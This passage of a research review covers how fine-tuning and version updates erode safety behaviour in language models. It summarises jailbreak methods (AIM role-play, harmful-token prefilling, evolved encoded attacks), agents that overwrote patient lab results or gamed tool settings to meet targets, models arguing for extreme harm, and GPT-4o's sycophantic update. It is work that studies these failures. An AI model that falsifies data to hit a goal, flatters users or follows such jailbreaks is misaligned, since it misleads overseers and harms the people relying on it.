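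Many of the riskiest examples were lists or sums. Rewriting the answers to 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the front, raised the success rate from 13% to 56%. Training on random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, gave a success rate of 41%. Choosing the least risky GSM8K problems instead cut this to 19% and lowered the model's mathematics scores by less than two points.

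The gradients do not fully explain these results. On a scale from −1 to 1, gradient similarity to harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. A negative value means harmful answers should become less probable, but training on random examples raised their success rate from 0 to 13%. The approximation describes only the first step of training, which ran for 25 steps.

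Guo and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but are not necessary for it. In their tests on Llama-3.1, the 100 examples least similar to harmful ones still produced a success rate of 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. But the ranking they describe uses only similarity to harmful examples, a method He and colleagues found unreliable. A second test supports their conclusion better. In that test, the lowest-ranked examples from the outlier search described earlier produced success rates between 62% and 71%.

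### The first few words of an answer

Safety training seems to mainly affect how an answer begins. Llama-2-7b-Chat opened 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the training mostly makes such openings more likely and changes little in the rest of the answer.

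The researchers tested this on the version of Llama-2 that had received no safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%, because the model had learned in pretraining that people who write those words usually go on to decline. Conversely, when they gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully 42% of the time.

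Reinforcement learning encourages this shortcut because it scores answers that the model writes itself. Once nearly all of those answers begin with a refusal, very few start badly, so the model does not learn to recover from a bad start.

A simple calculation shows why the result is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening times the probability of continuing from it. If safety training reduces the probability of the opening to 1% but leaves the probability of continuing at 90%, the model gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If fine-tuning then raises the probability of the opening to 50%, the model gives a harmful answer 45% of the time, even though the probability of continuing is still 90%. Ordinary training data can have this effect because the answers in it begin by complying with the request.

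Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of the model's responses. Training Llama-2 to summarize conversations raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4% without the limit, but only to 3.2% with it. The limit barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it lowered accuracy in mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. This is strong evidence because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause. For harmless data, however, it comes only from Llama-2, because the success rate for the Gemma model they also tested stayed below 3% even without the limit.

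*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this way. The Llama-2 model with no safety training gave fewer harmful answers when its answers started with an apology, so the apology may draw on what a model learned in pretraining. This complicates one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They cut a damaged model's harmful answers from 60% to 2% in the same way, and took this as a sign that its knowledge of safety had survived.

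### A small part of the weights

Another possibility is that refusals depend on relatively few weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss, separately for refusals and for ordinary instructions. It then identified the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

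In the Llama-2 chat models, setting a selected group of weights to zero, about 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while the models did nearly as well as before on ordinary tasks. This explains how a model can stop refusing harmful requests and keep its other abilities.

An obvious defence is to freeze that 3% of the weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this, but it withstood only small changes to the model. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. If so, fine-tuning can destroy refusals without changing those weights, even though removing them is also enough to do so.

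### Why some refusals last longer than others

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, propose that refusals are fragile because they are nearly the same whatever the request and unlike the rest of the model's writing. They call such a response an outlier mode, and argue that a model learns it quickly and loses it easily. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". For normal requests, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers.

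If a stock refusal is just a memorized string, a model should learn it the same way as any other string. The researchers trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for each request. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and produced them even for harmful requests they had not seen. They did not learn to reproduce the individual replies word for word.

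The gradients showed a similar pattern. The refusal and the unrelated sentence produced gradients of almost equal length (59 and 54), while the individual replies produced much shorter ones (7). A fixed explanation of why the model was refusing fell in between, at 26, so adding words to a refusal is not enough to make it natural. But these measurements used only four requests.

For the main experiment, the researchers needed safe replies that explained the particular harm in each request. They asked a chat model to write them, but 94% of its replies began with a stock refusal, so they had to weaken its safety training to get the explanations. They then trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with fixed refusals, the chat model's usual replies or the new explanatory ones. After training each model on another 10,000 ordinary examples, they counted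 how many of 520 harmful requests drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Safety replies used in training | Harmful answers after safety training (%) | After further ordinary training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49 | 75 |
| | Usual | 47 | 64 |
| | Explanatory | 29 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 24 | 87 |
| | Usual | 18 | 73 |
| | Explanatory | 11 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 42 | 80 |
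| | Usual | 38 | 69 |
| | Explanatory | 35 | 61 |

Models trained on explanatory replies were the safest at both stages. But they often started out safer, so their lower final rates do not by themselves show that they retained more of their safety. Qwen's rate rose by 30 points with explanatory replies and by 26 with fixed ones. Only Llama clearly lost the least safety with explanatory replies. It also kept more of its refusals with them when the further training used GSM8K, with its refusal rate falling from 68% to 34%, compared with 61% to 16% with fixed replies.

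A smaller test separates retention from initial safety more cleanly. The researchers had a model write many replies to each request and kept the safe ones. They then trained copies of the model to prefer different selections from this pool. A random selection gave the safest model at first, with 12% harmful answers, but further training raised this to 61%. Selecting replies that the original model was likely to produce gave 15% at first and 59% after further training. Selecting unlikely ones gave 13% and then 66%. All the replies were safe, so retention depended on how likely the original model was to produce them.

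The study therefore favours an explanation based on the form of the refusal. Its findings are consistent with Qi and colleagues' view that models learn a shortcut, but they cast doubt on the proposed remedy of training models to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues combined that method with fixed refusals, the three models ended at 76%, 85% and 82% harmful answers, about the same as without it. The result also fits an idea mentioned in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, that fine-tuning lets a model revert towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data. On that account, a model trained to give replies it would never have written after pretraining has further to revert.

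Better replies are only a partial solution. Even the best models in the table eventually gave harmful answers to most requests. When the researchers used preference training, which is closer to commercial practice, explanatory replies improved the final rates by only two to four points. The experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they have not separated the effects of length, variety, relevance and naturalness.

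### Updates that come with a guarantee

These explanations help a developer reduce the risk of an update, but none guarantees that a particular behaviour will survive it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues provide such a guarantee by restricting each weight to a range, which their method finds before any new training. If every weight stays within its range, the model's average score on an old task stays above a chosen minimum.

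Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 0.5. For an input of 2, the output must stay above 0.7. Any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives an output between 0.8 and 1.2, so the whole range is safe. If new training would move the weight to 0.9, the method sets it to 0.6 instead. In a real network, the method uses the range of possible outputs from each layer to calculate the range for the next.

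The guarantee holds for any new training data, even malicious data, because it depends only on where the weights end up. It does not ensure that the model will learn the new task well. On the old task, it covers only the average score on cases drawn from the same source as the test sample, so individual cases can still get worse, and it does not apply to new kinds of jailbreak.

The sample also has to be large enough. For a score between 0 and 1, the required margin is √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of test cases and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 330 harmful requests and β at 5%, the margin is 6.7 percentage points. To guarantee a harmful-answer rate of at most 10%, the developer would have to show that no permitted setting of the weights gives more than ten harmful answers on those 330 requests.

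So far the method has worked only at a small scale. The only whole network Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied it to was a three-layer model that recognizes handwritten digits. For photographs, they updated only the final part of a larger network. For language, they used commercial models from OpenAI and others to turn text into lists of numbers, then trained a single layer to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. They did not test refusals or any other generated text. Scaling up is difficult because the calculated ranges become wider and less realistic with each layer, and in a deep network the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

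### How far the mechanic is a good comparison

A mechanic replacing a pump can knock loose a hose that has nothing to do with the job. Fine-tuning can likewise damage something nobody meant to change, and a test of the new work will not reveal it. In both cases, the remedy is to check what is nearby as well as what was changed.

But the hose and the pump are separate parts, so a careful mechanic can work on one without touching the other. In a network, a single weight may contribute to both a refusal and an answer about a support ticket, so there may be no way to change one without the other. Damaging the hose is also a mistake, whereas a training step that weakens a refusal may be the step that best improves the new task. Better settings can reduce this damage, but it can occur even when the training program works correctly.

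The comparison with mechanical repair fails most clearly for parts that nobody touches. A mechanic can reasonably assume that a hose left alone still holds, but a retrained model may stop refusing requests even if the developer froze the weights behind its refusals.

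## Comparing successive versions of deployed models

Customers never use most of the models that researchers fine-tune, so several teams have instead given the same test to older and newer versions of commercial models. These comparisons can show that behaviour changed, but seldom why, because developers rarely publish what they did between versions.

### Changes behind one product name

Changing a product while keeping its name is the closest thing to maintenance. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models ChatGPT ran on that year. They asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. They also asked each question with AIM, a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot with no filters.

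| Model | How they asked | Direct answers, March (%) | Direct answers, June (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plainly | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | With the jailbreak | 78 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plainly | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | With the jailbreak | 100 | 96 |

On plain questions, GPT-4 improved greatly over the three months, while GPT-3.5 declined by only six questions. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but they could not check this. GPT-4 also stopped explaining its refusals. Its average response to these questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and a typical refusal became a single stock sentence. Zhang and colleagues later argued that such stock refusals are the easiest to lose in further training.

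GPT-4's drop from 78% to 31% on the AIM jailbreak is weaker evidence of general resistance to jailbreaks than it appears. AIM had the most votes of any jailbreak in a large public collection, so OpenAI could easily have trained or filtered against that particular wording.

Other tests in the study show that many answers can change even when average accuracy changes little. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips must therefore have made up between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions. At the upper limit, the other 4% of questions would have gone from wrong to right.

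GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. To measure how many answers change by chance, the study also ran each version twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%, so most of the difference between versions was not due to randomness.

Whether an update looks like a regression can also depend on how answers are scored. The researchers gave GPT-4 fifty programming problems and asked for the code only. In March, 52% of its answers ran and passed the tests without editing. In June, 10% did, because the new version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed. The code had improved, but a customer's program that fed it straight into another system would have broken.

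A more recent change to a model whose name stayed the same was much larger, and it was an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT treats users who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. Graders noted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

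Sam Paech, an independent researcher, designed the original version of this test and ran it in August 2025, just after GPT-5's release. He used an alias that, according to OpenAI, pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then in use in ChatGPT. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. When the audit team tested the same alias in early October, the proportions had roughly reversed.

Two teams ran the tests, but a difference in their methods probably didn't produce the change. The comparison used the same 14 opening prompts and the same grader, a fixed version of GPT-5, and Paech is a co-author of the audit. GPT-4o was tested through its own alias both times and scored about the same, so an accidental difference in method would have had to affect only the other model.

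The size of the reversal is less certain. Each result rests on 14 conversations, and human graders scored only the October ones. Their scores favoured helpful behaviour by 5.05 to 1.95, a much smaller margin than in GPT-5's grades. The audit also did not establish what OpenAI had changed. Whether outsiders can verify a change behind an alias is a separate problem.

An improvement followed a complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to argue for a given statement while GPT-4o played a person who doubted it. A second instance of GPT-4o judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases on topics such as human trafficking and mass murder, and in one conversation it argued for joining ISIS.

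The researchers sent an early version of their findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Persuasion attempts varied across the three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro that they tested, and the version available after they contacted Google made far fewer on the most harmful topics. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Google acted on the findings. If it did, this is the closest case here to an ordinary repair, in which someone reports a fault and the manufacturer reduces it in the next version. A test of persuasion can't show whether the change caused other problems.

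### Agents under pressure to reach a target

Most version comparisons concern successor models, so they bear on whether customers get safer behaviour more than on maintenance itself.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated workplaces that tempt an agent to break a rule to reach a target. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 are ineligible because a laboratory result is just over the limit, so an honest agent would invite 30 and miss the target. The model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the 25 results, reasoning without evidence that they were probably data-entry errors.

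Each workplace in ODCV-Bench has two sets of instructions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only gives it a strong incentive to do so. This makes 80 runs for each model. Four AI judges graded each run from 0 to 5, and a median grade of 3 or more counted as misconduct. The benchmark has since covered nine newer models and their predecessors from 2025.

| Product family | Misconduct, old → new (%) | Change in points (95% interval) | Average severity, old → new |
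|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0 → 62.8 | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) | 1.56 → 2.56 |
| GPT 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3 → 21.2 | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2 → 43.8 | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) | 1.76 → 1.67 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5 → 33.8 | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) | 1.47 → 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3 → 0.0 | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4 → 25.0 | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) | 1.96 → 0.92 |
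| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5 → 35.9 | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) | 1.68 → 1.37 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4 → 28.8 | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) | 1.49 → 1.18 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6 → 43.8 | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) | 2.35 → 1.82 |

Li and colleagues calculated each interval by drawing 40 scenarios at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the change. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. Misconduct rose in four families and fell in five, but only the rises for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero.

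Average severity clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro and clearly rose for Grok. GPT's rise could be noise. Nine families and two measures give 18 intervals, and if no family had really changed, about one interval would exclude zero by chance. Six exclude zero, so at least some of these changes are almost certainly real.

The GPT figures correspond to misconduct in about 5 runs for GPT-5.1 and 17 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 misbehaved in at least roughly a dozen cases that GPT-5.1 had handled properly. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 also served as judges and graded their own runs somewhat leniently, so the researchers excluded each model's verdicts on its own runs. Including those verdicts would have lowered each model's total by three runs, too few to account for either rise. However, no person checked the judges' grades.

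Both models could usually recognize what they had done wrong. When grading their own runs, Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 that way. Guo and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuned models, which seemed to still recognize harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them. The benchmark does not include these figures for the older versions, so it is unclear whether the gap between judgment and behaviour had grown.

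The results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. In two of them, the agent does nearly the same job, checking whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writing a report. Misconduct occurred in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal, but in 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a government grant. The intervals account for chance variation among scenarios like these 40, nearly half of which concern health care. They don't cover kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out.

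### Four generations of Gemma

A fixed set of prompts may suit one version better than another. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, avoided this by developing new attacks for each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models. A search program started from 400 harmful requests and varied their presentation, for instance as role-play or in a simple code. It sorted the attacks into 288 combinations of strategy, encoding and type of harm, and kept the most successful one in each. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and a small Llama model judged whether each answer was harmful.

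| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (billions) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Attacks that drew a harmful answer (%) | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Attacks that the model did not refuse (%) | 59.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 33.9 |
| Original requests that drew a harmful answer (%) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Successful attacks, cybercrime (%) | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Successful attacks, misinformation (%) | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |

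Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. The first version of the paper reported these differences as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.032. In November 2026, Mitra withdrew the claims after finding an error in the program that calculated the p-values. With three searches per model, p-values that low were impossible. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the highest three from the lowest three, so even perfect separation has a 10% probability of arising by chance.

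Mitra also made the definition of success stricter. The first version had counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, although many were harmless. The stricter definition cuts the success rates by a half to two-thirds and leaves the four models in the same order.

The original 400 requests may be better evidence than the evolved attacks. The percentages correspond to about 45 harmful answers from Gemma 3 and 21 from Gemma 2. If the requests are treated as independent tests, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some requests are similar, however, which makes this calculation less reliable. The small judge is also fallible, as a larger model gave the same label to only 34 of 46 answers that the judge had labelled harmful.

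Gemma 4 has the best overall score. Someone who moved to it from Gemma 2 would have gained protection against cybercrime but lost some against misinformation, where attacks succeeded about three times as often. The loss against misinformation is uncertain because Gemma 4's rate varied widely between the three searches.

### Why old attacks are a poor test of a new version

Mitra also replayed the attacks developed for each model on the other three, and between 1.4% and 7.9% of them drew a harmful answer. Attacks developed for newer models did about as badly against Gemma 1 as older attacks did against Gemma 3. An attack will usually do worse against any version other than the one it was built for, whether or not that version is safer.

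This could mislead a developer who tests updates with a library of old jailbreaks. Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2, because new attacks succeeded against it 33.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the attacks on Gemma 2. But if Google had tested Gemma 3 with only the old attacks, no more than 6.7% would have succeeded, and it would have looked about three times as safe as Gemma 2.

The same problem affects the 2023 test. AIM was popular because it worked on the versions of ChatGPT that people were using, and almost any change might have made it less effective. GPT-4's better handling of the plain questions is more convincing, because nobody had selected those for their success against the March version. Old jailbreaks are still useful as regression tests for known vulnerabilities, but they give little idea of how many new ones there are.

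### When fewer refusals look like less safety

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares four models with four newer ones from the same developers, using human ratings of harm. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts intended to draw out illegal, unethical or false material. Half of the prompts included images. The newer models answered the same prompts later than the older ones. People rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings.

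The paper reports that attack success rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Mistral's Pixtral models and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models. It attributes GPT's rise to prompts with images, where success rose by 18 points, while success with text alone fell by 4. These changes do not match the success rates in the main text, which are 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text alone for GPT-4o, and 27.4% and 26.2% for GPT-5. By those rates, success with text alone rose by 22 points.

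The stated changes do match a table in the appendix, which gives GPT-4o rates of 9% with images and 30% without. If an attack counts as successful whenever a rater gives the answer a 2 or more, the raw ratings reproduce the appendix's overall rates for every model except the older Claude, where they differ by about two percentage points. The table below uses the raw ratings and adds a stricter threshold.

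| Older → newer model | Rated at least mildly harmful (%) | Rated at least moderately harmful (%) | Blanket refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2 → 26.6 | 15.2 → 12.7 | 62.8 → 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7 → 19.1 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 12.9 → 1.4 |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62.4 → 54.9 | 53.4 → 43.4 | 2.1 → 0.8 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 38.6 → 33.9 | 30.9 → 26.9 | 31.1 → 40.0 |

At the stricter threshold, GPT improved. Its rise in harmful answers came entirely from those that raters called mildly harmful, which the scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. The most serious rating, "extremely harmful", fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude got worse at both thresholds, though by only 2.5 points at the stricter one.

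A possible reason is in the last column. Nearly two-thirds of the ratings of GPT-4o marked its answer as a generic refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and GPT-5 almost never gave one. A generic refusal is certain to get the lowest harm rating, but a rater may give a higher one to an answer that explains the danger or helps with the harmless part of a request. A model that gives such answers may be more useful and no more dangerous, but its attack success rate will tend to rise.

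Ford and colleagues recognize that refusals complicate the comparison, but they attribute Claude's low scores to high refusal rates. Their own counts do not support this, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave far fewer blanket refusals than GPT-4o and raters still found its answers less harmful.

Another difficulty is that apparently nobody rated both the older and the newer models, since seventeen people rated the older ones, twelve rated the newer ones, and the analysis counts 29 participants in total. If the second group was quicker to call an answer mildly harmful, the newer models would look worse even if their behaviour had not changed. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful. Mild ratings did not increase for Qwen, which suggests the second group was not uniformly stricter, but Qwen's newer model also gave many blanket refusals, which leave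 little room for disagreement. The second group could have settled the question by rating a few hundred of the older answers.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in other tests. In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found that the average score for harmful behaviour in conversations about delusions fell from 7.40 with GPT-4o to 2.26 with GPT-5, while the score for helpful behaviour rose from 2.39 to 3.22. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually tried to persuade people towards extreme harm when told to, and that GPT-5 almost never did in preliminary tests. The three studies may not have used identical versions of the models, but whether GPT-5 counts as a regression still depends on the kind of conversation and on how much a mildly harmful answer matters.

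### What else changes between versions

Even a real loss of safety may not come from retraining. Gemma 3 was the first generation of its family to handle images as well as text, and Mitra suspects that the new architecture disrupted the effects of earlier safety training. Gemma 4 also handles images and did better than all the others, so the loss was avoidable. Google may also have changed its training data or safety training methods, and Mitra could not tell these explanations apart.

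Greater ability can have a similar effect. A model that cannot decode an encoded request cannot give a harmful answer to it, so its successor may look less safe because it understands more attacks. To test for an effect of ability, Li and colleagues compared large and small models of the same generation, which they presume had the same kind of training. OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, misbehaved in 10 runs where the smaller gpt-oss-20b did not, and the reverse happened in 4. The larger model more often read the source code of its tools and found settings that would produce the number it needed, while the smaller one ran the tools as instructed and accepted the result.

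The two Qwen3.6 models showed the opposite pattern. The larger one behaved properly in 13 runs where the smaller one did not, and the reverse happened only once. Greater ability can evidently make an agent's conduct better or worse. An agent that can find a loophole needs the restraint not to exploit it, which a weaker agent would never have had to use, so misconduct can rise between generations even if training has removed no restraint.

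The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, using an alias that OpenAI provides for studying the app's model. The score for harmful behaviour was 7.40 in the app and 12.70 through the API. The app also scored forty times higher for suggesting outside help. The system prompt, filters and routing could contribute to this gap, as could differences in training. For GPT-5 the gap was small and in the opposite direction. Most studies test only the API, so they could report a regression that users of the app never experience, or miss one that they do.

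Many comparisons also cover more than one update. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 between the two versions of Opus in the agent benchmark, and Pixtral Large is both newer and bigger than Pixtral 12B. If behaviour worsens between the versions compared, any of the changes could have introduced the fault, and a later update could have partly repaired it.

A developer could separate most of these causes by testing a model before and after each stage of training, with the same prompts and filters throughout, and then testing the filters separately. Outsiders can't run these tests because they have access only to the finished product. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They intend their benchmark for finding regressions between versions and rule out using it to show what a particular kind of training did.

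### What the comparisons say about the three claims

Little evidence supports the claim that updates lower safety on average. Across the nine families in the agent benchmark, misconduct rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points and average severity fell by 0.13 on the five-point scale, both very small changes. These averages count every family equally. Weighting them by number of users would make the result depend mostly on a few products, and GPT's clear rise would count for much more than the uncertain changes in smaller families.

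There are too few cases of models being updated under the same name to calculate an average change in safety. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became safer on the tests in question, and GPT-3.5 became slightly less safe on one of them. Researchers are also more likely to write about a model whose behaviour reversed than about one whose behaviour stayed the same, so even a longer list of published cases would be a poor guide to the typical update.

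The comparisons are much better evidence that new versions bring new faults than of what causes those faults. The GPT result is the clearest, because an agent that behaved properly in almost every run was replaced by one that misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. Gemma 4's weakness on misinformation suggests that faults can appear in a version that is safer overall. A company whose software moves automatically to the newest version therefore has reason enough to test before switching, whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal to a developer choosing between retraining a model and adding a filter, but these studies do not identify it.

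Comparisons of successive versions provide the least evidence on whether updates cause faults that the usual tests miss. Showing this would require the developer's own test results for the updated version and evidence that the previous version did not have the fault. The persuasion study shows how an obvious test can miss a fault. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with extreme harm, but when told to persuade someone else to do the same things, it tried in 59 cases. Nobody has shown that an update introduced this weakness, and GPT-4o may have had it from the start.

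## What developers report about updates that went wrong

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. Its explanation in May 2025 came close to showing that the update had caused a fault that OpenAI's tests missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updated model was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, beyond flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, relays a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week,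 according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each involved new post-training, and staff often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and newer data.

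In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates an answer with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A simple version of the total is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight given to it. The April update introduced a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

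An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If OpenAI adds one new signal with 15% of the weight, the primary signal keeps 85%, and the honest answer wins 0.17 to 0.045. If OpenAI adds all three at 15% each, the primary signal keeps only 55%, and the flattering answer wins 0.135 to 0.11. Training would now push the model towards flattery, and testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

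Testing the combined model should catch such a reversal, and OpenAI did test it. The model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made their work part of the release process.

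OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This was weak evidence because OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn good ratings should do well whether or not its answers are good for people. A short trial would also tend to miss harm that builds up over many conversations, and OpenAI admits in its first account that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

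Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch warned that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

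### What an accident investigator would conclude

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o seems to have aggravated a known weakness. OpenAI describes the earlier version as more balanced, but its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time. By contrast, Waddington thought that inspections of the Liberators at Ballykelly were disturbing aircraft in a fairly satisfactory state.

OpenAI was trying to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, not responding to a failure, so its reason for the update fits the comparison with maintenance poorly. An airline would class the update as a modification. Reliability-centred maintenance would not call for it, since the update did not address any particular way in which the old model failed.

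The closest match is maintenance that disturbs something that already worked. According to OpenAI, the additions weakened a protective effect of the primary reward signal, which the team did not intend to change. OpenAI then focused its release tests on what it already knew to check. A sycophancy test would have served as a failure-finding task.

As in the fine-tuning experiments, the training program probably worked correctly and still caused the damage. It made highly rated answers more likely, but OpenAI had chosen the wrong way to rate them. OpenAI needed to rate answers differently or test its rating method for side effects, because running the same training more carefully would not have helped.

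The size of the change was also a poor guide to the risk. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, but it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". In program code, by contrast, Purushothaman and Perry found that larger changes were more likely to cause faults, so a reviewer can at least give them more attention.

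OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than the sequence of events. The company calls it an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". A controlled investigation would involve retraining the model with different combinations of the changes. Testing just the three that OpenAI named would mean comparing eight versions, including one with none of them. OpenAI reported no such experiment. Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible, but it doesn't show which part was.

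It is also unclear from OpenAI's two accounts whether it had trained models on user ratings before this update. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of teaching its models, but in the second it describes them as an additional signal introduced in this update. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. If earlier updates had used the ratings safely, the fault may have come from how heavily OpenAI weighted them in this update, or from the other changes, rather than from the ratings themselves.

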